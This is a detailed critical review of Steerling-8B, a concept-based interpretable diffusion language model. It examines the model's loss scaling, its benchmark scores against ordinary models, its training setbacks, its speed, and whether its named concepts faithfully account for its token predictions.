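The description of the final training phase suggests that this didn't happen. Madsen and colleagues measured the loss after a phase in which the probability of using the true known concepts fell from 0.5 to 0. They say this phase brings the model to its deployment configuration, where no labels exist.

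But their account of the unknown concepts is inconsistent. The main text defines a probability of replacing the unknown part with its target, which is computed from the true labels. The settings table lists this probability as 1 for the final phase, which would mean the output head always receives the target. Yet the appendix explains the same value as full reliance on the model's own unknown concepts. The table probably uses the reverse convention, since its value starts at 0 and rises to 0.5 earlier in training, while the main text describes the probability starting at 1 and falling.

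Even if the replacement did occur, it would reveal the labels only if the program kept the old residual. If the program recalculated the residual afterwards, the parts would again add up to the original hidden state, and the labels wouldn't leak. The validation losses probably reflect the model's own concepts, but Madsen and colleagues never say so directly. Guide Labs released Steerling without the training code, so outsiders can't use the release to check how the scaling runs worked.

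### Predicting Steerling-8B's loss

Madsen and colleagues tested their formula by fitting it to the small diffusion models with concepts and then predicting the loss of Steerling-8B, which used 7.6 × 10²² FLOPs, about 246 times the largest budget in the fit. The formula with a floor predicted 2.61 nats, 0.11 below the measured 2.72. The straight power law was off by 0.47 nats.

An error of 0.11 nats is fairly good for such a long extrapolation, especially because the small models trained only on real web text, while Steerling-8B also trained on synthetic text, academic papers, mathematics and code. The result suggests that developers can roughly forecast a larger concept model's loss before training it, and that scaling from 5 billion to 8 billion parameters caused no serious problems.

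The forecast is much weaker evidence of how much building in concepts raises the loss. Steerling-8B's perplexity is about 12% higher than predicted, so the forecast is too coarse to detect a penalty of a few hundredths of a nat. More importantly, nobody trained a plain 8-billion-parameter diffusion model on the same text. The forecast compares a concept model only with smaller concept models, so it could be perfectly accurate even if every model in the family were much worse than its plain counterpart.

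The curves for plain diffusion models can't reliably show how a plain counterpart to Steerling-8B would perform. Their fitted floor is 2.658 nats, only 0.06 below Steerling-8B's measured loss. If that floor is correct, no plain model of this type could do much better than Steerling-8B, however large. Extending the plain family's power law from about 3.4 nats instead gives an estimate of 2.4 for the counterpart, about 0.3 nats below Steerling-8B. But the floor's uncertainty interval is almost 0.9 nats wide, and the same kind of extrapolation failed for the concept family.

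The 2.72 figure also isn't comparable with the loss of an autoregressive chatbot. For a diffusion model, the value depends heavily on how many words the test hides and how it combines the results. Madsen and colleagues applied four estimation methods to the same plain diffusion models and got irreducible losses from about 1.9 to 3.4. The diffusion families can still be compared with each other because all of them use the same method, but an 8-billion-parameter autoregressive pair would be much more informative for chatbots.

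### What happens without the residual

In all the comparisons so far, the residual could carry information to the output head even if the concepts represented it poorly. Madsen and colleagues also trained a diffusion model without a residual, so the output head received only the sum of the known and unknown concepts. This is the closest they came to testing how much a real bottleneck raises the loss.

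The backbone had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 20 or 30 billion tokens (the paper gives both figures). The model without the residual had a higher validation loss from the start, and its loss was still well above that of the model with the residual at the end. The paper charts this gap but does not give its size in nats. Removing the residual also lowered accuracy from about 0.36 to 0.31 on HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the most plausible of four continuations of a passage. Guessing would score 0.25, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance.

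Other changes to the module had little effect on the loss as long as the residual remained. Increasing the number of unknown concepts per known concept from three to five made no measurable difference. Neither did giving each unknown concept its own full embedding instead of building it from 256 shared vectors, or ending the use of true known labels during pretraining. This would be expected if the residual compensates for whatever the concepts leave out. It also limits what the scaling study can show, because a module whose design hardly affects word prediction doesn't constrain that prediction much.

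The test without a residual may exaggerate how much a bottleneck hurts performance, because the unknown concepts could vary in only 256 independent directions, while the model's hidden state had 2,304 dimensions. The named concepts had to supply the rest. Giving the unknown concepts full embeddings might have recovered much of the lost performance, but Madsen and colleagues tried this only with the residual present. It would also have made the test of interpretability less demanding, since more of the prediction could then pass through unnamed units.

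In another respect, the test understates how much full explanations would raise the loss. Even without the residual, the model still had about 100,000 unknown concepts. A model restricted to the named ones would have to predict "the" and "th" from topics, tone and similar labels, and would presumably do far worse.

Madsen and colleagues removed the residual at only one model size, so nobody knows whether this larger penalty grows with scale. They kept the residual partly because they were unsure how the penalty would change.

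### Evidence from protein models

Ismail and colleagues built concept-based protein models with between 24 million and 3 billion parameters, and report no significant increase in perplexity over unconstrained models. Some of the models' 718 concepts describe a protein's source organism or biological function, and others are physical properties, such as molecular weight, that a program can calculate from the protein's sequence.

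They measured perplexity on 10,000 antibodies from a single dataset and compared their models with two existing families, LBSTER and ESM2, which have no concept layer:

| Perplexity | 24 million | 150 million | 650 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With concepts | 4.29 | 3.20 | 2.48 | 2.50 |
| LBSTER | 8.20 | 2.97 | – | – |
| ESM2 | – | 4.84 | 3.41 | 3.01 |

At 150 million parameters, the concept model's perplexity is 8% higher than LBSTER's, but at 24 million it is about half of LBSTER's. The concept model also does better than ESM2 at every size where both have a result. The concept layer alone is unlikely to explain such large differences in both directions. LBSTER and ESM2 are separate models with their own training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of concepts the way a comparison of two models differing only in the concept layer would.

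It also does not show that the penalty stays constant. The concept model's perplexity is 34% below ESM2's at 150 million parameters, 27% below at 650 million and 17% below at 3 billion. The concept model did not improve between 650 million and 3 billion parameters. The concept layer's penalty may grow with model size, but the antibody test might also have become too easy to distinguish the larger models.

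Ismail and colleagues trained two other kinds of model on the same proteins and concepts. Both receive the concept values as input, and one also learns to predict them. At 150 million parameters, their perplexities were 2.62 and 2.74, lower than the concept model's 3.20. But they had a considerable advantage, because some of the concept values were calculated from the complete protein, including the parts the models had to predict.

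A small loss penalty for proteins might not carry over to chat. The protein model's vocabulary has only 33 tokens, so it has about 22 concepts for every token, while Steerling-8B has about one named concept for every three tokens. Many protein properties have exact values, whereas a label such as "sarcasm" depends on someone's judgement.

The protein models also compute each concept only once for the whole sequence, so "molecular weight" adds the same amount to a given amino acid's logit at every position. This can make the amino acid more common throughout the protein, but it can't explain why the amino acid appears at position 57 and not at position 58. The unlabelled part of the model has to supply that information, much as it would have to supply "th" after "87" in the football report. A concept layer that leaves most position-by-position choices to unlabelled units may raise perplexity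 only slightly, but a chatbot's token explanations are supposed to account for those choices.

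## Is a concept-based model as useful as an ordinary one?

A model can predict text well and still be a poor assistant. During the second half of Steerling-8B's pretraining, its average validation loss held roughly steady, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell by about a quarter from its peak, ending at 29.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model had lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing.

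Equal perplexity therefore wouldn't show that a concept-based chatbot is as useful as an ordinary one. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, an August 2026 paper that diagrams Steerling-8B's structure, calls Steerling-8B the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design, so most of the evidence comes from that model.

### Scores against ordinary models

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B, before it was trained as a chatbot, with six open models of similar size. HellaSwag, WinoGrande and PIQA test common sense. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, GSM8K contains school-level arithmetic word problems, and MATH contains competition math problems. All scores are percentages.

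| | Year | Average | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steerling-8B** | 2026 | **51.6** | 46.4 | 44.4 | 8.0 | 52.3 | 70.3 | 64.2 | 75.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2023 | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 4.3 | 46.3 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2023 | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 6.0 | 48.1 | 75.4 | 70.5 | 79.2 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 2024 | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 16.0 | 53.1 | 79.1 | 77.3 | 80.6 |
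| Gemma 1 7B | 2024 | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 24.3 | 53.2 | 81.2 | 72.3 | 81.2 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2025 | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 31.4 | 45.9 | 70.5 | 74.8 | 73.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2024 | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 19.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 77.2 | 80.1 |

Steerling-8B has a higher average than the two oldest models only because of GSM8K. On the other six benchmarks, it averages 52.9, compared with 54.0 for LLaMA2 and 54.6 for DeepSeek.

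Its results are also uneven. It scores within a point of LLaMA3 on ARC-Challenge and about four points lower on GSM8K, but 19 points lower on MMLU, where it beats guessing by only about half as much as LLaMA3 does.

Steerling-8B is even weaker at coding. It solves 8.5% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and 11.0% of MBPP, another set of small programming tasks. Madsen and colleagues report these scores but leave coding out of their comparison with other models.

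The other models' scores come from reports by their developers, who may have used different prompts and scoring rules. OLMo 2's 79.8 on ARC-Challenge probably reflects a different test format, since every other model scored between 45 and 54. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but a 19-point gap on MMLU is hard to explain by differences in testing.

### "Within 10%" of models with more compute

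Madsen and colleagues conclude that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of models trained with 2 to 16 times more compute. This is roughly right, since the six other models average 57.8 and Steerling-8B is 6.2 points, or 10.7%, below them. But the two models from 2023 lower that average. Steerling-8B is 17% below the average of the other four and 23% below OLMo 2.

Percentages of raw scores also make the gap look smaller than it is, because guessing would average about 25 across the seven benchmarks. If we count only points above that level, Steerling-8B is 19% below all six models and 29% below the four stronger ones.

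Part of the gap between Steerling-8B and LLaMA3 comes from the difference in compute. An ordinary model trained with as little compute as Steerling-8B would probably also score below LLaMA3. But Steerling-8B also had better training text than LLaMA2, mostly a recent, heavily filtered web collection that Meta did not have when it trained LLaMA2 in 2023. Better text improves a model's scores at the same compute, so a model can beat LLaMA2 with less compute even if its concept module does some harm.

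Newer models would be a harder test. The best average in the table rose by 18 points between the 2023 and 2024 models, with almost no increase in size. The comparison leaves out OLMo 3, which came out in 2025 and has a 7-billion-parameter version, although Madsen and colleagues took two of OLMo 2's scores from the OLMo 3 report and fine-tuned Steerling-8B on OLMo 3's instruction data. If progress continued at a similar rate, Steerling-8B is further behind the small models of 2025 and 2026 than it is behind those in the table.

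### How much did the concepts cost?

The models in the table differ in compute, data and design as well as in whether they have concepts, so comparing them doesn't show whether a concept-based model is as useful as an ordinary one. Guide Labs ran a better test in 2025 by training pairs of models on the same data, one with the concept module and one without. It tested three sizes of autoregressive model and three of diffusion model. Within each pair, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose along almost the same curve.

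This version of the module had no residual, so the result seems to conflict with the later experiment, in which removing the residual clearly reduced accuracy on HellaSwag. The unknown concepts may explain the difference. In the paired models, each unknown concept apparently had its own full embedding, so together they could carry almost any information in the hidden state. The later version restricted them to 256 directions. If so, the paired test shows that a concept module reduces performance little when its unlabelled part is wide, which is a much weaker result than showing that readable concepts reduce it little.

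The five benchmarks were HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science. None of them tests broad factual knowledge, mathematics or code, the areas where Steerling-8B is furthest behind.

### How much did diffusion cost?

Ismail and Adebayo compared three models with 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on 150 billion tokens from the same collection. The autoregressive model had the highest average accuracy for a given amount of text. The causal diffusion model, which has Steerling-8B's design without the concepts, came second, closer to the autoregressive model than to the standard diffusion model. According to their fitted curves, a tenfold increase in compute reduces errors by about 16% for the autoregressive model, 15% for causal diffusion and 8% for standard diffusion.

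Diffusion probably cost Steerling-8B some accuracy, but it can't be the main reason for the low scores. LLaDA is also a diffusion model, of the less efficient standard type, yet it averages 61.8. It is also the best of the six for judging the concept module, because it is similar in size and has no concepts. Steerling-8B matches LLaDA on HellaSwag and beats it on PIQA and ARC-Challenge, but is 20 points behind on MMLU and 26 behind on GSM8K. A concept module could conceivably damage knowledge and arithmetic while sparing common sense, but Madsen and colleagues found and tested two other causes that would produce the same pattern.

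### Too much masking and too little mathematics

Madsen and colleagues raised the typical share of tokens hidden from their diffusion model from 20% to 80% over the course of pretraining. They chose this schedule because it gave a slightly lower validation loss than random shares in tests on a 1-billion-parameter model. In the full run, scores on MMLU and WinoGrande began to fall when the share reached about 50%. With 80% of the tokens hidden, a passage may no longer contain enough information to determine which fact is missing.

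The pretraining text also contained little mathematics and code, slightly over 100 billion of its 1.2 trillion tokens. The team noticed the resulting weakness only at the end, because none of the five benchmarks they ran during training covered either subject.

To find a remedy, they trained separate copies of the finished model on another 10 billion tokens each, varying the text or the masking. They then chose random masking and a mixture of web text, code, academic writing and mathematics for the 150 billion tokens of mid-training.

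| | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 29.8 | 14.0 | 4.9 | 59.6 |
| + 10 billion tokens, mixed text, random masking | 41.6 | 32.8 | 5.5 | 62.8 |
| + 10 billion tokens, mixed text, 80% masking | 28.0 | 35.5 | 5.5 | 62.8 |
| + 10 billion tokens, half mathematics | 37.6 | 44.1 | 3.7 | 61.6 |
| + 10 billion tokens, code only | 30.3 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 58.3 |
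| Final version, + 150 billion tokens | 46.4 | 44.4 | 8.5 | 64.2 |

The second and third rows differ only in masking, and the MMLU score is almost 14 points higher with random masking. This is strong evidence that heavy masking caused the drop in MMLU. The comparison doesn't support the same explanation for WinoGrande, where the score recovered equally well under both schedules.

Just 10 billion tokens of better data tripled Steerling-8B's math score on GSM8K, so its lead over LLaMA2 comes from a late change in its training data. Its coding improved much less. By the end of mid-training, the model had been trained on more than 120 billion tokens of code and still failed more than 90% of HumanEval problems, so a shortage of code is at best part of the explanation. Nobody has tested whether the concept module contributes to this weakness.

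Because of these setbacks, we shouldn't attribute the whole gap to concepts. Steerling-8B's final MMLU score is about the same as those of LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, which have no concept module. Some of the problems are also normal for a new design, since developers of standard models can copy settings that others have already tested at scale. A second attempt would probably do better, but without a version of the same size that lacks the concept module, nobody can say how much of the gap would remain.

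### The chatbot version

The gap was larger after Madsen and colleagues turned Steerling-8B into a chatbot. They tested the chatbot on six benchmarks, adding two harder multiple-choice exams (MMLU-Pro and GPQA) and dropping the common-sense tests.

| | GSM8K before | GSM8K as a chatbot | MMLU as a chatbot | Average of six as a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steerling-8B** | 44.4 | 49.2 | 44.6 | **33.6** |
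| LLaMA2 7B | 13.1 | 29.0 | 44.1 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.4 | 63.0 | 48.2 | 37.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.5 | 74.6 | 61.1 | 51.7 |
| LLaDA 8B | 70.3 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 48.7 | 78.3 | 68.4 | 55.4 |

Steerling-8B's average is 26% below the mean of the other five. Some of this gap comes from the new benchmarks, which give more weight to knowledge and mathematics. But Steerling-8B also gained less from fine-tuning. On GSM8K, LLaMA3's lead over it grew from about four points before fine-tuning to 29 points after, and DeepSeek went from 27 points behind it to 14 points ahead.

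Meta also trained its LLaMA chatbots on human preferences, which Steerling-8B's developers did not do. That can't explain the gap between Steerling-8B and LLaDA, because Steerling-8B's developers based their supervised fine-tuning on LLaDA's. The concept losses, which stayed on during fine-tuning, might have hurt Steerling-8B's performance, or it might have learned less mathematics before fine-tuning. An otherwise identical run without the concept losses would help to tell these explanations apart, but Madsen and colleagues don't report one.

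The fine-tuned model also sometimes left a whole 64-token block empty. In its training data, the last position in a block was often an end-of-text token, and the model fills in its most confident prediction first. It would therefore put an end-of-text token in the last position, then another just before it, and so on until the block contained nothing else. The developers fixed this by preventing the model from choosing that token. They had not seen this problem when they generated text from LLaDA in a similar way.

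The questions in all six benchmarks have short correct answers, so the scores don't measure whether the chatbot keeps to a requested format, remembers what a user said three messages earlier, or writes replies that people like. The training data included conversations with several turns, but the reported results include no multi-turn test and no human ratings. The same was true of the toxicity chatbot that Sun and colleagues built from Llama3-8B. No published evidence shows whether a concept-based chatbot is as good to talk to as an ordinary one.

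Steerling-8B is available as a chatbot in an invitation-only preview, described in *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026). Users can click on a passage of a reply to see its main concepts, or turn concepts up and down. When asked about the fauna of Africa, the chatbot described land animals; after the user amplified "Marine Sea Life", it wrote about fish. Plant and Guo acknowledge that rewording the prompt can often achieve the same thing. They consider suppressing concepts more valuable than amplifying them, because prompts are less reliable at keeping something out.

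In one example, the chatbot was asked to describe a computer scientist and described a man. Suppressing the concept "Person-Role Nouns" made the description gender-neutral. The paper says this gives more confidence in using the chatbot to support hiring, but a neutral description of an imaginary person is no evidence that the model would rank real applicants fairly. Still, benchmark averages don't measure this kind of control, and if it worked reliably, some organisations might reasonably prefer a less capable chatbot that has it.

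### Tests by outsiders

Every benchmark score for Steerling-8B so far comes from the company that built it. Morishige (2026), in *Can You See What's Inside?*, looked for third-party benchmarks in March 2026 and found none. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* analyses the model's structure but does not test its abilities.

Morishige, an engineer at the Japanese company Classmethod, ran the base model on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer that Nvidia sells for AI work. The test was informal and used a handful of prompts without scoring the results. The model continued a sentence about renting an apartment with sensible advice about location and transport. When Morishige turned up a concept for landlord and tenant law, the model wrote about unpaid rent and eviction instead. Its Japanese made no sense, as might be expected from a model trained mainly on English.

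### Speed and memory

In the same test, the model produced 50 tokens at 3.0 tokens per second and 154 tokens at 1.5 per second. At the slower rate, a reply of 400 tokens, or about 300 words, would take almost four and a half minutes. Morishige found this considerably slower than an ordinary model of the same size, and thought that unoptimised software was the main cause and that the unusual hardware probably contributed.

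The concepts add little to the model's memory use or running time. It needed 16.3 GB of memory, about the same as any model with 8.4 billion parameters at the same numerical precision. Steering three concepts at once added about 0.3 seconds.

How the model generates text matters more. In their benchmarks, Madsen and colleagues ran the whole network once for each token, as an ordinary chatbot does, but each run processed a block of 64 positions instead of one new token. Diffusion models can be fast only if they fill in several positions per run. vLLM's *DiffusionGemma* (2026) describes a model that does this, working on 256 tokens at a time. When a chatbot serves only a few users, loading the network's parameters from memory takes most of the time, and the processor has spare capacity. Producing many tokens per load can then make replies very fast.

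Steerling-8B could in principle also fill several blanks at once, but the quality of its text might suffer. Suppose a sentence needs the name of an American city in two blanks, and the model considers "New York" and "Los Angeles" equally likely. If it fills both blanks at once, it may write "New Angeles", because it picks each word without knowing the other. The chatbot's benchmark scores come from the slower, more careful method, so they don't show how well it would do at a competitive speed.

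The base model can handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, roughly 3,000 English words, so a long document or conversation won't fit. When Morishige tried the model, it also couldn't run on vLLM or llama.cpp, two programs that many developers use to serve open models.

### Reinforcement learning and long reasoning

Steerling-8B's training stopped at supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers. Developers of ordinary chatbots usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Developers also use it to teach models to work through a problem at length before answering, which helps most with mathematics and code. These are Steerling-8B's weakest subjects, so reinforcement learning might improve it a lot, although the method works poorly when a model almost never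 produces a right answer to reward.

Several features of the model would make it harder to train on its own answers. Common methods use the probability the model assigned to its answer. An autoregressive model computes this exactly, but Ismail and Adebayo had to estimate it for their diffusion models by averaging over 128 random samples. Training also requires an enormous number of practice answers, which a slow generator takes a long time to produce. The context of 4,096 tokens also leaves little room for long reasoning.

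It is also unclear whether the concepts would keep their meaning. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised the measure of overlap between known and unknown concepts from 1.55 to 2.86, even with the loss that discourages such overlap still in use. Madsen and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could reward a model for the concepts it uses as well as for its answers. That would give developers a new kind of control, but it could damage the explanations. A model rewarded for activating "step-by-step reasoning" might learn to activate the concept without reasoning any more carefully.

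## Do the named concepts really account for the tokens?

A token's logit can split exactly into named parts even if the names mean nothing. Suppose an engineer generates 160 random vectors for an ordinary chatbot, names each one after a topic, multiplies it by a random activation, and calls the rest of the hidden state the residual. The parts add up to the hidden state, so their contributions add up to every logit. If the engineer removes the vector called "illness" and keeps everything else fixed, the logit of "hospital" changes by exactly the amount the explanation implies, but the explanation is useless because nothing connects that vector with illness.

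For the sum to explain a token, the named parts must have helped to produce it, and their names must describe them. Madsen and colleagues divide these requirements into five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concepts are part of the computation that produces the token | The output head receives the "illness" vector |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts how changing a concept changes the logit | Switching off "illness" lowers "hospital" by the stated amount |
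| Validity | Training prepared the model for such changes | The model has met similar states before |
| Interpretation | The description fits what the concept variable represents | The "illness" unit represents illness |
| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a chosen fraction of the prediction, and the explanation states the remainder | "Illness" and the other concepts supply most of the score |

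They call a model inherently interpretable if its training produces all five. The definition doesn't set the maximum error for agreement or the minimum fraction for coverage, so whether a model passes depends partly on the limits someone chooses.

### Nativeness and agreement

The random vectors satisfy agreement. They also satisfy nativeness, at least formally, if the program adds the parts back together before the output head. Steerling-8B does the same addition, and its residual makes up for any error in the concepts. So these two conditions don't distinguish its concepts from random vectors while the model is writing.

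Training does distinguish the concepts from the random vectors. Dropout removed part of the residual, so Steerling-8B predicted words better when its concepts carried useful information. Training put no such pressure on the random vectors.

Agreement is also exact only at the last layer, so an explanation can miss how the network reached its answer. When a user asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the network might retrieve "Darwin" first and then activate "evolutionary biology" because that concept is associated with him. The concept would still add to the logit of "Darwin", but it would not have led the network to the name. The list of contributions would look the same if the concept had come first.

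The training labels add to this ambiguity because they describe a whole chunk, including words the model has yet to predict. The concept units therefore learn to forecast the topics of the coming text. A high "football" activation before "striker" may partly mean that the rest of the passage is likely to be about football. That is useful information, but it describes the coming text more than it explains why the model produces it.

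Different training runs might also give different explanations. Madsen and colleagues criticise post-hoc methods because two equally accurate models can produce contradictory explanations of the same output. Their remedy is to fix the concept library before training, so that every run uses the same concepts. Two models will then both have a unit called "illness", but it may contribute different amounts to "hospital" in each. Many sets of activations can add up to the same hidden state, because there are 33,732 named vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions and a residual absorbs any difference. Training two copies from different random starting points and comparing their concept contributions would show how stable the explanations are.

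### Coverage

To measure coverage, Madsen and colleagues define the concept contribution of a prediction as

$$\frac{|s_{\text{known}}| + |s_{\text{unknown}}|}{|s_{\text{known}}| + |s_{\text{unknown}}| + |s_{\text{residual}}|},$$

where each $s$ is the part of the token's logit that comes from the known concepts, the unknown concepts or the residual. They average it over predictions on held-out text. It rose from 0.62 early in pretraining to 0.85 at the end, then to 0.876 after mid-training and 0.893 in the chatbot version.

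The average concept contribution of 0.876 includes unknown concepts as well as named ones. In the earlier example of splitting one logit, the named concepts contributed 2.40 to "hospital", the unknown concept 1.05 and the residual 0.95. The concept contribution is therefore 78%, but the named concepts' share is only 55%. The results for Steerling-8B give only the combined figure, so the named share is unknown. An average of 0.876 is consistent with a named share of 0.80 or of 0.05.

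Counting the unknown concepts is also hard to reconcile with Madsen and colleagues' definition of a concept as a variable paired with a description. An unknown concept has no description until someone writes one after training, so a strict reading of the coverage condition would exclude any that nobody has described yet.

The metric can improve when a model becomes harder to understand. Removing the residual automatically raises it to 1.0, no matter how much of the prediction then passes through unknown concepts. In tests on a model with 1 billion parameters, the metric was also slightly higher when each unknown concept had its own full embedding, which gave the unknown concepts more capacity.

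The absolute values create a further problem, because large terms that cancel out still count as contributions. In this invented example, the model chooses between "hospital" and "hotel":

| | hospital | hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Known concepts | +10 | +10 |
| Unknown concepts | −9 | −9 |
| Residual | +1 | −1 |
| Logit | 2 | 0 |
| Concept contribution | 95% | 95% |

The known and unknown concepts nearly cancel, leaving the same +1 for both words, so they don't affect the choice between the two. The residual makes up only 5% of the measured contributions but accounts for the whole preference for "hospital". If these were the only two candidates, "hospital" would have a probability of 88% with the residual and 50% without it.

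Cancellation can also make the metric too low. The formula adds up the known concepts' contributions before taking the absolute value, so if "illness" contributed +5 and "travel" −5, the known part would count as zero even though both concepts mattered.

A pattern like the one in the table could plausibly occur in Steerling-8B. Its reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to represent whatever varies from token to token within a chunk. The named concepts might therefore raise the logits of football words in general, while the unknown concepts determine which one is chosen. In that case, the named concepts could contribute much of the total score but have little effect on the choice of word.

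A more informative test would compare each chosen token with its closest alternative and count only the contributions that differ between them. Another would remove the unknown concepts and the residual, leaving only the named concepts, and measure how much the loss rises.

### Do the names make sense to people?

The interpretation condition requires the concepts to have suitable names, and a language model wrote the names for Steerling-8B's concepts. Because a language model can invent a fluent name for almost any collection of words, Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people.

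For each concept $c$, they found the words $w$ that were unusually common in the chunks with that label, using the ratio

$$\text{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}.$$

If "offside" makes up one word in 1,000 in football chunks and one in 100,000 overall, its lift is 100. The researchers gave nine people lists of high-lift words for 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. The participants named each list and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly its words formed a recognisable concept. Of the 303 ratings, 55% were 4 or 5, 27% were 3, and 17% were 1 or 2.

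Eight people then rated how well several candidate names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from:

| Candidate name | Average rating (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas's name | 3.98 |
| A name written by another participant | 3.50 |
| The name of a different concept with a similar meaning | 2.72 |
| The name of a neighbour in the library's subject hierarchy | 2.08 |

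The participants could clearly tell good names from merely related ones, and they preferred Atlas's. The comparison somewhat favoured Atlas, because the language model was given 50 to 100 tags to name each concept, while the participants had only the word list. Atlas's advantage was smaller for concepts whose word lists were hard to recognise. This suggests that its names reflect the evidence, since a model that merely invented plausible names should do no better where the evidence was clearer.

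The study supports the library's concept names, although its 34 concepts are about 0.1% of the library. It does not test whether Steerling-8B's units match those names, because the word lists came from labelled training text and the results do not depend on the trained model.

### Do the names fit the units?

Each unit in Steerling-8B has a detector, which computes the activation from the hidden state, and a separate embedding, which determines which tokens the concept makes more or less likely. Training could make these two parts correspond to different concepts, so the unit's name has to fit both. A unit called "football" would be misleading if it activated on football reports but promoted words about cooking, or the reverse.

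Madsen and colleagues evaluate the detectors by the concept loss on held-out text, which is 0.002. This sounds impressively small, but the loss averages over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. Suppose each chunk has eight labels, about as many as the annotator assigned in tests. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, $p = 8/33{,}732$, would have a loss of

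$$-p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p) \approx 0.0022.$$

A baseline that gave common concepts a higher probability than rare ones would reduce this further, still without using the text. Because 0.002 is rounded, it doesn't show whether the detectors are much better than this baseline. It would be easier to interpret the proportion of labels that the detectors find and the proportion of their detections that are correct.

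For the embeddings, the researchers listed the tokens that each concept promotes most, and Mistral-Small rated how well they matched the concept's name and description. The average for a random sample was 3.77 out of 5 after mid-training, where 3 means that some tokens fit but many are off-topic, and 4 means that most fit. This is good evidence that the embeddings are not arbitrary, especially because nothing in pretraining directly rewarded such a match. However, Mistral-Small also wrote the original tags and the names, so it may miss its own labeling errors.

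The rating also ignores the tokens that a concept makes less likely. Madsen and colleagues found that subtracting the concept "academic and commercial publishing" promoted unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints", so in normal use the concept must lower the logits of those tokens. The name helps a reader understand why the concept raises "paperback", but not why it lowers "breakpoints".

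Such side effects are hard to avoid in a large library. At most 4,096 of the 33,732 embeddings could be at right angles to one another, so many concepts must also affect words that belong to other concepts. Madsen and colleagues write that giving each concept its own embedding avoids superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has dimensions. Each concept has a separate name and activation, but all the embeddings still share 4,096 dimensions.

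### Concept leakage

A unit can detect its concept perfectly and promote all the right words but still encode other information, a problem called concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues, who cite a 2021 paper by Mahinpei and colleagues on this problem, give the example of a "sports" unit that could also encode gender.

Suppose a model has to fill the gap in "The player thanked [blank] coach" with "his" or "her" in two passages, one about a men's match and one about a women's match. Both passages have the label "sports". The "sports" unit adds 4 times its activation to the logit of "his" and nothing to the logit of "her". All numbers are invented.

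| | Men's match | Women's match |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of "sports" | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Effect of "sports" on the lead of "his" | +3.6 | +2.4 |
| Effect of everything else | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Lead of "his" over "her" | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Probability of "his" | 65% | 35% |

The "sports" unit is correctly active in both passages. Its contributions are exact, and switching it off would change the logits as predicted. But the model's pronoun depends on how strongly the unit is active, which in this case depends on gender. A user who reads "sports: +3.6" could not tell that the unit carried information about gender.

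Steerling-8B's concept loss would do very little to prevent this, because it depends only on the combined probability for the whole chunk. If "sports" has an activation of 0.9 at five tokens and zero elsewhere, that probability is 0.99999. If the activation is 0.6 at the five tokens, the probability is still $1 - 0.4^5 \approx 0.99$. The concept loss differs between the two cases by about 0.01 nats for this concept, or 0.0000003 nats after averaging over the library. The unit's activation could therefore vary widely whenever that helped to predict the next word, with almost no increase in the concept loss.

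The causal tests miss leakage because they measure only whether the unit has the stated numerical effect. A better test would check, across many passages about sport, whether the activation of "sports" predicts the athletes' gender. Researchers could also replace each active concept's value with its usual value and measure the loss again. If the loss rose, the model had been using differences in activation strength that the names don't convey.

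### Do the explanations improve with scale?

Madsen and colleagues report that all four of their interpretability metrics improve with more training compute: the concept loss, the concept contribution, the match between concept names and promoted tokens, and the overlap between known and unknown concepts. Compute alone explains 50% to 75% of the variation between models (measured by $R^2$). A formula that treats the numbers of parameters and training tokens separately explains 62% to 94%.

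The separate formula also shows that no single way of allocating a compute budget is best for every metric. Larger models have lower concept loss and less overlap between known and unknown concepts, but the match between names and promoted tokens improves mainly with more training text.

Both formulas gave predictions for Steerling-8B from the small diffusion models:

| | Better if | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured |
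|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap of known and unknown concepts | lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match of names and tokens (1–5) | higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Madsen and colleagues emphasise that the overlap was lower than the compute formula predicted. But it was two and a half times what the other formula predicted, which fits the small diffusion models better, with an $R^2$ of 0.94 against 0.75. Extending the compute formula to very large models brings the concept contribution to 1.0, whereas under the other formula it levels off at about 0.86 for diffusion models. The data are not yet sufficient to tell whether the residual would shrink to zero.

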